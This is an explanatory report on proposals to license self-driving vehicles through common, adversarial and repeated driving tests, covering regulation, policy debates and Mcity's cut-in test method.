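# Driving tests and repeated recertification for self-driving vehicles

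## What would it mean to give a self-driving car a licence?

A self-driving vehicle does all of the driving itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions, without anyone having to watch the road. Self-driving vehicles already carry paying passengers in several cities. Someone first has to decide that they drive well enough, and countries differ in who makes that decision and what evidence they require. One proposal is to license self-driving systems as human drivers are licensed. A system would earn a licence by passing a common, repeatable set of hard driving tests, and would have to pass again at intervals or when its maker changed the software.

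The word "licence" perhaps makes the idea sound more familiar than it is. Driving exams developed around people and technical approvals around machines, and neither quite suits a self-driving system.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Many new cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but that alone does not make them self-driving. The usual scale for classifying these systems comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving and a person remains responsible for watching the road. SAE calls only Level 1 "driver assistance", but this report uses the term for both levels because the person's responsibility is the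 same. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is running, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older wording of the scale, which separates the upper levels by what happens when the system signals a person to take over. At Level 3, nobody has to supervise the system from moment to moment, but a person must be ready to respond to the signal. A Level 4 system can keep driving even if nobody responds, though only in certain driving modes. A Level 5 system would be able to drive on every road and in all the weather that a human driver could handle.

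The levels describe whichever feature is running, not the car. One car may offer a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorways, and a licence for the second would provide no information about the first. Careless use doesn't raise a feature's level either. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it.

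The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, lists what an ADS takes over. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of operating a vehicle: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals so that others notice the vehicle. The task does not include choosing the destination or the time of the trip. The original text divided the work by time span, with milliseconds for a steering correction that keeps the car in its lane and seconds for judging whether a gap in traffic is big enough. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time spans but kept the distinction between controlling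 the vehicle's motion and deciding on manoeuvres.

No present system drives everywhere. Its maker designs it for a set of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers roads, speeds, weather, hours and sometimes the kind of traffic. One system's domain may be a few car parks at no more than 30 km/h, the limit that the 2026 amendment sets for automated valet parking. Another's may be the streets of a city, day and night, except in heavy snow. An assessment of an ADS means little unless it specifies the domain. Human licences also carry restrictions, such as a requirement to wear glasses, but only a few, so a person who passes the test in a quiet town in June may legally drive through the capital in a January storm.

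### The vehicle and the driver

Road law took shape when the vehicle and its driver were clearly separate. States regulated the vehicle through technical standards. A typical braking standard sets a speed, a surface and a stopping distance, and the car passes if it stops within that distance. States tested the driver with exams, which check whether the candidate sees well enough, knows the rules and can handle a car in traffic with an examiner in the next seat.

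London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an autonomous vehicle would typically need one licence as a vehicle and another as a driver, and that the two have traditionally been granted on quite different grounds. A vehicle standard sets a tolerance for performance in a well-defined setting, and the authority does not need to know how the vehicle meets it. A driving exam is much looser. It tests some knowledge and driving on a simple course, on the assumption that anyone who passes has the abilities needed for arbitrary real-world driving.

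An examiner can reasonably infer from a short drive how a person will drive elsewhere, because the two have so much in common. No examiner checks whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, because any candidate can be assumed to. The examiner cannot assume this of software, which might complete the same drive by relying on cues that are missing two streets away.

London and Danks, who work in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, trace the gap between the two halves to the judgement of what behaviour suits a situation. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. The driver also decides when to use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed itself. An automated system has to work out what kind of situation it is in and then choose suitable behaviour. To test that ability, a regulator would need to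 know whether the range of situations is closed or open-ended, which features identify each situation, whether the sensors can detect those features in all conditions, and how quickly the vehicle recovers from a mistaken reading.

They conclude that no existing form of regulation could assess the ability, and doubt that a conventional performance standard for it is possible. They were writing in 2018, four years before the Commission's regulation. They also say the difficulty depends on how open the setting is, so it is smaller for a system confined to a car park than for one in a city centre.

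### Type approval, self-certification, permits and safety cases

Several legal and technical arrangements already do part of the work that a licence would do, and the terms are easy to confuse.

Type approval is permission that an authority gives, before sale, for a design and every vehicle built to it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the authority certifies that a "type", meaning a group of vehicles that share specified features, meets the technical and administrative requirements. A designated laboratory may carry out the tests. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, declaring that it matches the approved type. The European Commission's regulation on automated driving counts vehicles as one type if they do not differ in essentials such as the design of the driving system or vehicle features that strongly affect its performance.

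Under the American system of self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government acts afterwards if they do not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency in charge, issues no approvals, though it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. The test procedures in the standards govern the agency's tests. NHTSA (2020) reaffirmed in a notice that a maker may certify a vehicle that cannot be tested using those procedures as written.

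An operating permit allows a company to run vehicles in a certain place or as a certain service, often with conditions on the area, hours or fleet size. A vehicle with type approval can still need a permit, because the Commission's regulation leaves member states free to regulate the use of fully automated vehicles in traffic and their safe operation in local transport services.

BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. It takes the form of a document or, more often, a large collection of them. The method comes from hazardous industries, where it spread after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard from the American standards organisation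 UL, requires a safety case and describes it as a set of claims, argument and evidence covering the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety.

One claim in a safety case might be that the vehicle will not hit a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at night within its domain. The argument would be that its sensors detect people from further away than its stopping distance, and the evidence would be track measurements, simulation runs and road logs. A driving test can supply some of that evidence, but an assessor reading the safety case judges the whole argument, including whether the claims cover the right dangers.

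A safety case usually comes with a safety management system and in-service monitoring. The safety management system is the maker's documented and audited processes for finding and controlling risk throughout the driving system's life. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting data on how the approved system performs on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these rules centre on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures.

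### One decision, thousands of drivers

An examiner who passes 1,500 learners in a year judges each one separately. If she misjudges one of them, one poor driver is on the road, and the others would share that driver's particular weakness, such as braking late, only by coincidence.

A company could register 1,500 driverless taxis of one type in a year, which is the limit per type under the European Union's small-series scheme. The Commission lifted that limit for automated valet parking in March 2026. After two years at the limit, the company would have 3,000 vehicles running the same software under one approval. If that software brakes late when a child on a scooter comes out from between parked cars, it does so in all 3,000. An examiner who misses the weakness lets the whole fleet onto the road with it, and an authority that later discovers it and withdraws the approval may take every vehicle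 out of service.

Then the company sends out an update overnight, and by morning 3,000 cars are running software that no examiner has tested. They may brake earlier for scooters, which was the purpose of the update. They may also react more slowly to something else, such as a cyclist at dusk, and nobody will know unless someone checks. Human drivers also change through practice, age and illness, but they do so gradually and one at a time.

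An authority therefore needs a way to tell which driver it approved. The Commission's regulation covers changes to the code with a software identification number, which the maker defines and which represents information about the software relevant to the approval.

London and Danks argue that other changes matter just as much. They describe a delivery truck that carries packages from an airport to a few depots along controlled roads. Its owner then starts sending it to arbitrary addresses in a city. The hardware and software are the same, but the truck faces a wider range of situations, so the assumptions behind the first safety evaluation no longer hold. London and Danks call the combination of hardware, software and assumptions about the setting an "ensemble", and want regulators to re-evaluate its safety whenever any element changes.

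### The proposal in five parts

Most driving tests for machines use scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations whose details the tester can vary. For example, if a car cuts in from the left, the tester can vary its speed and how close it comes to produce hundreds of test cases. In a simple scenario for automated parking from the 2026 amendment, the tester places an object in the vehicle's path just after a curve. The object is about as small as the smallest road user the system can detect. The vehicle has to detect the object and stop, then continue once the tester has removed it.

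With that vocabulary, the proposal for a machine's driving licence comes apart into five elements:

1. A common test. Every system faces the same examination, or one that the examiner draws from the same pool by the same rules, whoever built the system.
2. Repeatability. The examiner can run the test again under the same conditions, and can therefore compare one maker's system with another's, or this year's software with last year's.
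3. Adversarial difficulty. The examiner chooses or generates situations because they are likely to make the system fail, and does not simply sample ordinary traffic.
4. Permission that depends on passing. A system that fails may not drive on public roads, or may not do so in the conditions where it failed.
5. Renewed testing. A pass holds until a set date or until the system changes in some relevant way, and after that the system has to pass again.

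People tend to accept or reject these features as a package, but each can exist without the others. The human licence has them only in part. Drivers must pass a common test to get permission to drive, but the test is only modestly difficult, since examiners do not stage emergencies such as a child running into the road. It is also only roughly repeatable, because traffic differs from one candidate to the next. In many countries, a driver who passes at eighteen never takes the road test again.

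Other combinations are possible. A consumer organisation could put every system through one hard test and publish the scores for buyers to judge, without any change in the law. A manufacturer could use a private simulator to search for situations that defeat its own software, which would be adversarial testing without a common test. A braking trial on a dry track is highly repeatable but not adversarial. An authority can also make permission depend on a safety case, without a fixed set of scenarios. London and Danks propose that a regulator keep vehicles off the market until they meet safety benchmarks. The first benchmarks they suggest are hours driven without human intervention and tolerable accident rates, and shared tests designed by the regulator would come later.

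"Testing again" needs the most careful definition, because it can refer to quite different events. A regression test is a technical check that a developer runs after a change, to see whether what worked before still works. A developer may run thousands of them in a week without telling any authority. Recertification is a decision, by someone with the power to refuse it, that a system, a vehicle or a maker still meets the conditions of its approval. It may happen on a fixed date or after a change, and it may be based on a repeat of the original driving test, a regression test, an audit of the maker's processes, or a year of monitoring data from the road.

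## Who has proposed a driving test for machines, and should it be compulsory?

University researchers, a European safety organisation, the World Economic Forum and the director of a test track have all called for a machine driving test. Nearly all of them take the human driving licence as their starting point. They differ on what the test should contain, when a system should retake it, and whether manufacturers could opt out.

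### What a human examiner takes for granted

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, began *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* with what the human test checks. They thought computer vision would easily pass an eyesight test and programmers could load the rulebooks of all fifty states. But no American state tests whether a candidate can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, and computer vision was poor at recognising such hazards.

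They had other reasons for wanting a test. Prototypes struggled in bad weather, and some crossed the centre line on curves even in good weather. All of Google's disclosed mileage came from in and around Mountain View and Austin, which it had mapped in detail. On rare occasions, a car would also have to choose between two crashes. Some of this describes the prototypes of 2015 and is now dated. The lasting reason is that makers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in how well they drive, as people do.

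American states license young people in stages. A learner drives under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as limits on night driving, and only later gets a full licence, on the theory that easy driving prepares a person for hard driving. Sivak and Schoettle rejected this theory for machines. Experience does not give a fixed version of a system the hardware or software it lacks, so a year of daytime driving does not help a car whose sensors do not work in the dark. A maker can train the next version on what the fleet recorded, and Sivak and Schoettle accept that machine learning is essential to development, but that version is a new candidate for the test.

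The two researchers did accept restricted licences. A maker that trusted its cars everywhere except at night and in snow could take a test for the remaining conditions and receive a provisional licence. After upgrading the vehicle, it would take the unrestricted test. In present terms, this is licensing by operational design domain, with a retest each time the domain grows. The researchers would test each new model rather than every car, as the trade publication CIO explained. They describe no retest for an update that leaves the permitted conditions unchanged.

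In *Automated vehicles need 'driving tests'*, published in April 2016, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, called on the European Union to include such a test in its safety approvals for new cars. The EU then had 28 members, each with its own road rules, and ETSC wanted an independent check that a car on sale across Europe could follow all of them. *License tests for autonomous cars* (Taylor, 2016) described the idea as a standard "driver's licence".

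ETSC also raised the problem of software updates early. In *Prioritising the Safety Potential of Automated Driving in Europe* (2016), it asked how regulators could hold cars to common standards when Tesla was already changing the behaviour of its cars through over-the-air updates, but it did not answer the question.

### Two lessons from drug trials

Two proposals from 2018 borrowed from medicine and came away with nearly opposite lessons.

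London and Danks abandon ordinary performance standards and propose that a new agency approve self-driving vehicles in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Developers would begin in simulation and on closed courses, deliberately varying the conditions to find where the system starts to fail. The vehicle would then drive on real roads under close monitoring, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. In the last phase, trained engineers would supervise the vehicle in its intended setting and log their interventions so that the agency could quantify its reliability there. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring the vehicle and could order changes.

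London and Danks argue that an agency learns little from a maker's claim of two million accident-free miles unless it knows where and in what conditions the cars drove them. They would therefore let the agency demand all of a maker's data from design, development and testing, and would require the agency to protect trade secrets.

The other proposal is an essay from The Conversation, which Scientific American reprinted as *Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*. Its author, who develops autonomous shuttles, draws a simpler lesson from the FDA, that a regulator can judge a treatment by its results without knowing how it works. Human drivers and driving software would go through the same scenarios many times, and any car that did at least as well as the people could go on sale. The scenarios would include a vehicle coming the wrong way and a police officer whose signals contradict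 the traffic lights. The author would test software updates in the same way.

Under the essay's proposal, a regulator can therefore test the software without examining how it works, while under London and Danks's, the regulator has to examine its workings, or at least read the assumptions its developers made. Testing without that examination is cheaper and protects trade secrets, but a good result applies only to situations like those in the test. The essay's benchmark is also less precise than it looks, because someone would have to decide which humans to put in the other car, and a sober professional would set quite a different pass mark from an average motorist.

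### From a virtual licence to a national test

By 2020 many regulators were tracking self-driving cars through incident reports and counts of "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver has to take over. Both become available after the car is on the road. The World Economic Forum's *Roadmap to ‘Virtual Driver’s licence’ for Autonomous Vehicles Can Accelerate Development* (2020) offered regulators a framework for testing cars beforehand, in simulation and on physical courses. A regulator would assemble partners and resources, define milestones, choose the tests for each, then run a reporting programme and revise it. The milestones range from a basic safety assessment before deployment to increasingly complex evaluations, according to the Forum's description in ThePrint.

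This plan is also graduated, but Sivak and Schoettle's objection does not apply, because the stages are meant to help the regulator, not to teach the car. It is less clearly a common test, because each authority would draw scenarios from its own streets. This would make the results more relevant locally but harder to compare with those of other cities. AAA Northern California, a motoring organisation with its own test site for automated vehicles, supported the framework.

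Henry Liu has since called for a single federal test that a self-driving car would have to pass before using public roads, as Krisher (2024) reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*. Liu directs the institute where Sivak and Schoettle wrote their paper, and runs Mcity, the university's mock town for testing vehicles. The car would have to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and notice and yield to a small pedestrian. In the same interview, however, Liu acknowledged that the test might be voluntary.

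Liu was no firmer a year later. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, he and Mcity's managing director, Greg McGuire, proposed Mcity's own two-part test, which combines a road test of basic competence with a test of the most dangerous scenarios. Makers or third parties could run it at any suitably equipped site, and a maker would self-certify after passing. Liu and McGuire have an interest in the outcome, since they are offering their own method as the national benchmark. Liu does not mention a retest in either article.

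Measured against the five parts of the licence, the proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Common test | Repeatable | Deliberately hard | Must pass to drive | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivak and Schoettle | Yes | Not discussed | Partly (snow, flooded roads) | Yes | To widen the licence |
| ETSC | Yes, across the EU | Not discussed | Not specified | Yes, within vehicle approval | Left open |
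| London and Danks | Shared benchmarks first, shared tests later | Partly | Yes | Yes, one setting at a time | After any change |
| Essay in Scientific American | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After software updates |
| World Economic Forum | Within one jurisdiction | Yes | In the later stages | If the regulator adopts it | At each milestone |
| Liu and McGuire in The Hill | Yes | Yes | In the second part | Unclear | Not mentioned |

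Only the essay's author asked for all five outright.

### Acting before the harm or after it

The argument for a compulsory test usually begins with timing. Liu calls American regulation "reactive" because, under self-certification, the government investigates after something has gone wrong. Recent events support him. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo, the Alphabet company that provides the most paid robotaxi rides in America, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. An examiner could stage either situation, and the 2018 essay listed construction zones.

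Another recent case fits less well, because a driving test would not have settled it. In September 2026 Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi, when the cars were already on the road in Austin. The agency was acting after the fact, but the dispute is over whether Tesla went through the federal process for vehicles that depart from the existing standards.

Waiting for failures before acting has some advantages. The regulator does not have to guess which situations will cause trouble, and a single recall can correct a whole fleet. A test can include only the failures its designers have thought of. This seems a good reason to keep recalls alongside a test, but not to do without one, because the public would then discover the foreseeable failures too.

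### The cost of waiting

If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their use for a test will lead to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate how many in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them.

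In the first scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, so the cars reach the same share of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 futures.

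Those two futures differ by 520,000 lives over 20 years of delay, or 26,000 for each year of delay. At that crude average, even a three-month test would lead to 6,500 more deaths if it delayed the entire technology by that long. Anyone who wants a compulsory test ought to address that figure.

One reply is that the delay in RAND's slow scenario comes from demanding near-perfection, while Liu is asking for a basic test, which he says should be "small cake" for any company confident enough to deploy on a large scale. Holding up one maker also doesn't hold up all of them. London and Danks accept that their more demanding scheme would slow some development, but they think the delay is worthwhile, as societies do with drugs.

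A deeper difficulty is that the model assumes the cars are safer on the day they go on sale. Kalra herself pointed out that no accepted method existed for telling whether a car had reached a chosen level of safety, and a licensing test is an attempt to supply one. If the car is in fact worse than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road saves lives. Kalra did not favour releasing cars as soon as they were barely better than average either. A backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, she said, and the right point probably lay somewhere in between. (RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

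Slotkin (2026) makes the same argument in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, which estimates that tens of thousands of lives a year are at stake and blames slow adoption partly on people's illusion that they are all above-average drivers. The evidence for the argument is also stronger than it was in 2017. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied third-party insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. Liu and McGuire cite the result as a reduction of 88 per cent in property claims and 92 per cent in bodily injury claims.

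Those figures are strong evidence against holding Waymo back for long, but they don't apply to newcomers without a record, the companies that a compulsory test would mainly restrain. Waymo should pass most of such a test quickly. A failure on school buses would still be worth knowing about, because a very good average can hide a specific and dangerous gap.

### Buyers and bystanders

London and Danks argue that market pressure fails to make self-driving cars reliable, as it does with drugs, because failures injure and kill people and buyers can hardly foresee them. Someone whose phone proves unreliable, by contrast, can buy another brand next time.

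The argument is somewhat weaker now that much self-driving happens in taxis. Robotaxi passengers buy only a ride, and the driving system is often chosen by a company that has engineers and data and must satisfy an insurer. The Swiss Re study suggests that an insurer can form a well-informed view of a system, but it needs data from many millions of miles, so its judgement comes late for a new system.

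Protecting bystanders is a stronger reason for a compulsory test than protecting buyers. A cyclist has no say in who wrote the software of the car behind her, and giving buyers more information will not help her. London and Danks concede that the last phase of their own plan would test vehicles on members of the public who, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not consented. They reply that some learning on real roads is unavoidable, and that an agency able to halt the experiment would protect the public better than it is protected now.

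### Who should mark the test?

In January 2026 a House subcommittee discussed a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous vehicle safety. It would require makers to complete a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, testified that this amounted to a quiz that makers write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in".

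He was exaggerating slightly. As Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains, a maker would have to give the Department of Transportation its safety case on request, but would not need anyone's approval before selling the cars. Brooks wants mandatory standards, independent review and a vision test for the vehicles. He would also include Level 2 driver assistance in the federal programme, because it has contributed to more deaths and injuries over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. Far more cars have Level 2, so the comparison does not show that it is more dangerous, but a licence for automated systems alone would not cover it.

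His complaint treats whether a test is compulsory and who carries it out as one question, but American practice separates them. Under self-certification, the standards are compulsory, but makers certify their own compliance. Under the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), NHTSA tests the cars itself and awards up to five stars, but a car with a poor score can still go on sale. Brooks credits the programme's success to that independence, because a bad result pushes the maker to improve. He opposed a bill that would let makers submit their own NCAP results.

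NHTSA now appears to be moving toward a compulsory test that manufacturers would apply to their own vehicles. Its chief, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026, in an interview that Claims Journal carried, that he wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. According to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated driving and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agenda scheduled the first request for public comment for October 2026, and Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends.

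Such a rule would, at least in theory, address the complaint about acting too late. But it would meet Brooks's objection only if NHTSA repeated the tests itself, often enough that manufacturers expected it.

The mildest alternative is a voluntary test run by an outside body, which Liu has not ruled out. NHTSA proposed a voluntary scheme, AV STEP, in December 2024, but it consists of review and reporting, and Liu and McGuire object that it gives no guidance on how to test. Brooks calls reliance on voluntary standards "a fool's errand", since any participant can ignore them at any time. He is speaking of standards written by the industry. An independent laboratory could avoid that fault, but it could not make companies take its test. Makers that expected to fail would have the most reason to refuse, unless a city or an insurer insisted on seeing the result.

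### Would a pass earn trust?

Liu and McGuire cite an AAA survey in which only 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car and six in ten said they were afraid to. They argue that a shared national benchmark would overcome this fear. Liu adds that a company that had passed the test would meet less resistance from the cities it wants to enter.

The claim that a certificate would build public trust is the weakest part of the case. The survey figures measure fear, but they do not show that a certificate would reduce it. Liu and McGuire themselves report that Waymo was providing 250,000 rides a week without a national test. A certificate might also damage trust if a licensed car killed someone, and Liu acknowledges that no test could prevent all crashes.

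London and Danks have a more convincing version of this argument. A company selling cheap cars that look like the good ones but drive worse could win customers on price, and its crashes could turn people against every maker, which is close to the backlash Kalra feared. On this view, a compulsory test helps careful companies by removing their worst competitor, even if it doesn't reassure passengers.

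### Small firms, fixed designs and inexpert agencies

An examination costs roughly the same for a small fleet as for a large one. If a full round of tests cost $3 million, a company with 3,000 cars would pay $1,000 per car, and a company with 50 would pay $60,000. The shared tests that London and Danks foresee would partly solve this problem. Matching the test to the domain would also help, since a shuttle confined to a car park does not need a motorway exam. Small firms would still pay more per car, and retesting after every change would multiply the difference.

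Fixed standards can also become outdated as vehicle designs change. Federal rules assumed a human driver and still required a manual brake pedal in June 2026, when NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for driverless vehicles. Morrison's approach is to keep the performance requirements and remove the design requirements. A driving test fits that approach fairly well because it assesses how a car behaves, whichever sensors it uses.

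A driving test can also standardise the wrong behaviour. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a car would pass by obeying the traffic laws or by breaking them as people do, for instance when joining a motorway where everyone is well over the limit. Whoever writes the marking scheme has to choose, and every car will then drive that way.

Critics may doubt that public agencies know enough to set such a test. The World Economic Forum designed its framework partly so that regulators would not have to be experts in autonomy, as Gizmodo put it. London and Danks expect an agency to build up knowledge over time, but acknowledge that the industry might capture the agency.

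Regulators need expertise even without a driving test. Sidley's lawyers note that the SELF DRIVE draft describes the required competencies with words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", which reasonable regulators and makers may interpret differently. An official reviewing a safety case has to resolve those differences again for each maker. With a driving test, experts resolve most of them once, when they write the test, and an ordinary examiner can then run it.

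### The contest in Congress

The main legislative fight of 2026 has been over safety cases and state powers, and has hardly touched on a driving test. The SELF DRIVE draft would have stopped states from prohibiting the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case. States probably could not have required their own test before sale, though Sidley thinks they might have kept some authority over vehicles already in use, such as the power to revoke an operating licence.

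Business largely welcomed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the draft in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and other companies pushed for the bill and that unions opposed it. Brooks objected that the states would lose their powers without a federal safety standard for automated driving to replace them.

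The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her name and voted no, but said she still expected both parties to agree on a law. Rules for trucks have advanced more easily. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles operating between states. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the House Energy and Commerce Committee would reach consensus on the wider bill.

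## How is an adversarial driving test built and scored?

Whoever sets a driving test for self-driving vehicles, whether a federal agency or a private test track, has to choose the traffic situations, decide how hard to make them, and define failure. Mcity has published its method in enough detail for an outsider to follow a single situation, such as the cut-in, from start to finish.

### Hard traffic and deliberate attacks

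"Adversarial" can also refer to deliberate attacks, as it does in computer security. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists attackers who alter camera images or road signs, send false GPS signals, deceive the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) or inject faults into the software. The difficulty in an adversarial driving test comes from road users who behave badly in realistic ways, such as cutting in too close or stepping off the kerb without looking, and not from anyone tampering with the vehicle.

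*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists both complicated surroundings and deliberate attacks among the threats to self-driving systems, so a regulator has reason to test for both. A system could pass every traffic test and still misread a stop sign that a vandal had covered with stickers. The two kinds of test need different skills and equipment.

### From a description to a test case

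Zhong and colleagues set out three levels of detail at which engineers describe a scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario gives each variable a range, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and a tester can run only concrete scenarios.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to the cut-in for the Driver Licensing Test, the first part of Mcity's programme. It reduces the cut-in to two variables: the distance between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to change lanes. Both are relative because the tester treats the vehicle under test as a black box and cannot set its speed. The other car then changes lanes at a constant speed along a fixed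 curve and does not react to the tested vehicle.

These simplifications make the manoeuvre easy to stage on a track, but they leave a lot out. Zhong and colleagues describe five layers of a scenario: the road itself, fixed equipment such as signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. Mcity's cut-in test varies only the moving objects and assumes daytime, dry weather and a 30 mph limit. A perfect score would not show how a vehicle handles cut-ins in the rain.

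Liu and his colleagues then extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded driving, and calculated how often each combination of distance and speed difference occurred. This kept the test close to situations the vehicle would meet in service.

They then graded every combination by the braking it would require. In the simplest calculation, which ignores reaction time, the required braking is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. If the tested vehicle is closing at 5 metres per second and the gap is 10 metres, it must slow by 1.25 metres per second every second. With a gap of 4 metres, the figure rises to about 3.1. If the other car is pulling away, no braking is needed.

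The researchers set five risk levels based on how hard human drivers in the same recordings braked when someone cut in on them.

| Risk level | Share of recorded drivers who braked harder than the case requires | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% | No |
| Low | 10% to 80% | Yes |
| Medium | 1% to 10% | Yes |
| High | Less than 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | None | No |

Finally, they divided the low-, medium- and high-risk areas into cells, with smaller cells where the risk was higher, and used the centre of each cell as a test case. This gave 46 test cases for the cut-in.

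The top level determines whether the test is fair, since no examiner should fail a vehicle for a crash that nobody could have avoided. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers on hard scenarios and argued that a system should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, but that anything worse lies outside its operational design domain. They acknowledge that this boundary is vague, because nobody has a method for defining a domain completely.

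Mcity's boundary is measurable, but it may be too lenient. It is based on the hardest braking that drivers used in 11,701 cut-ins, and a car might be able to brake much harder. A machine that reacts faster than a person might avoid some of the collisions in the excluded zone, but the test would not show whether it could.

### Marking the cut-in

The tester runs each case three times, because neither the system nor the test equipment behaves identically every time. One collision in any run fails the case, one failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. The 2025 version had 14 scenarios and 723 cases, for a total of 2,169 runs.

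On the track, the other car is a dummy mounted on a low robotic platform that the tested vehicle can drive over without damage. A child-sized dummy on a smaller platform represents the pedestrian. The crew attaches only a satellite positioning unit to the tested vehicle, so that the platform can match the vehicle's speed and position and start the manoeuvre at the right moment. The driving system receives no data from this equipment and must rely on its own sensors. An outside examiner can therefore test a car without the maker's help.

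*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) revised the method and renamed it the Behavioral Competency Test. The main change is to the number of cases a scenario needs. The researchers assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass others within a certain radius of it. This radius is one divided by the risk, so it shrinks as the risk grows. The tester adds cases until the calculated confidence exceeds a chosen target. With a target of 95 per cent, the cut-in now needs 36 cases, according to the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

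That 95 per cent depends on the assumption about neighbourhoods, which the test does not check. For the cut-in, the researchers assume that no hidden failure lies near a case that the vehicle has passed. But in 2025 they found that Autoware, an open-source driving system, got stuck in a small roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. A fault that narrow could easily lie between two cases that the vehicle had passed.

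The revised test also records how the vehicle avoided each collision. It measures the margins, such as the shortest time to collision, and grades the behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. A vehicle that brakes much harder than necessary may avoid the car in front but be hit from behind. These grades do not affect whether the vehicle passes.

Both versions of the test use 14 scenarios. In 2025 the researchers matched these to crash types that make up 71.5 per cent of crashes in the area, while Part II gives a lower figure of 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Both figures count broad crash types, such as rear-end or head-on crashes, so a vehicle that passes would not necessarily avoid that share of crashes.

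### Finding the hard cases

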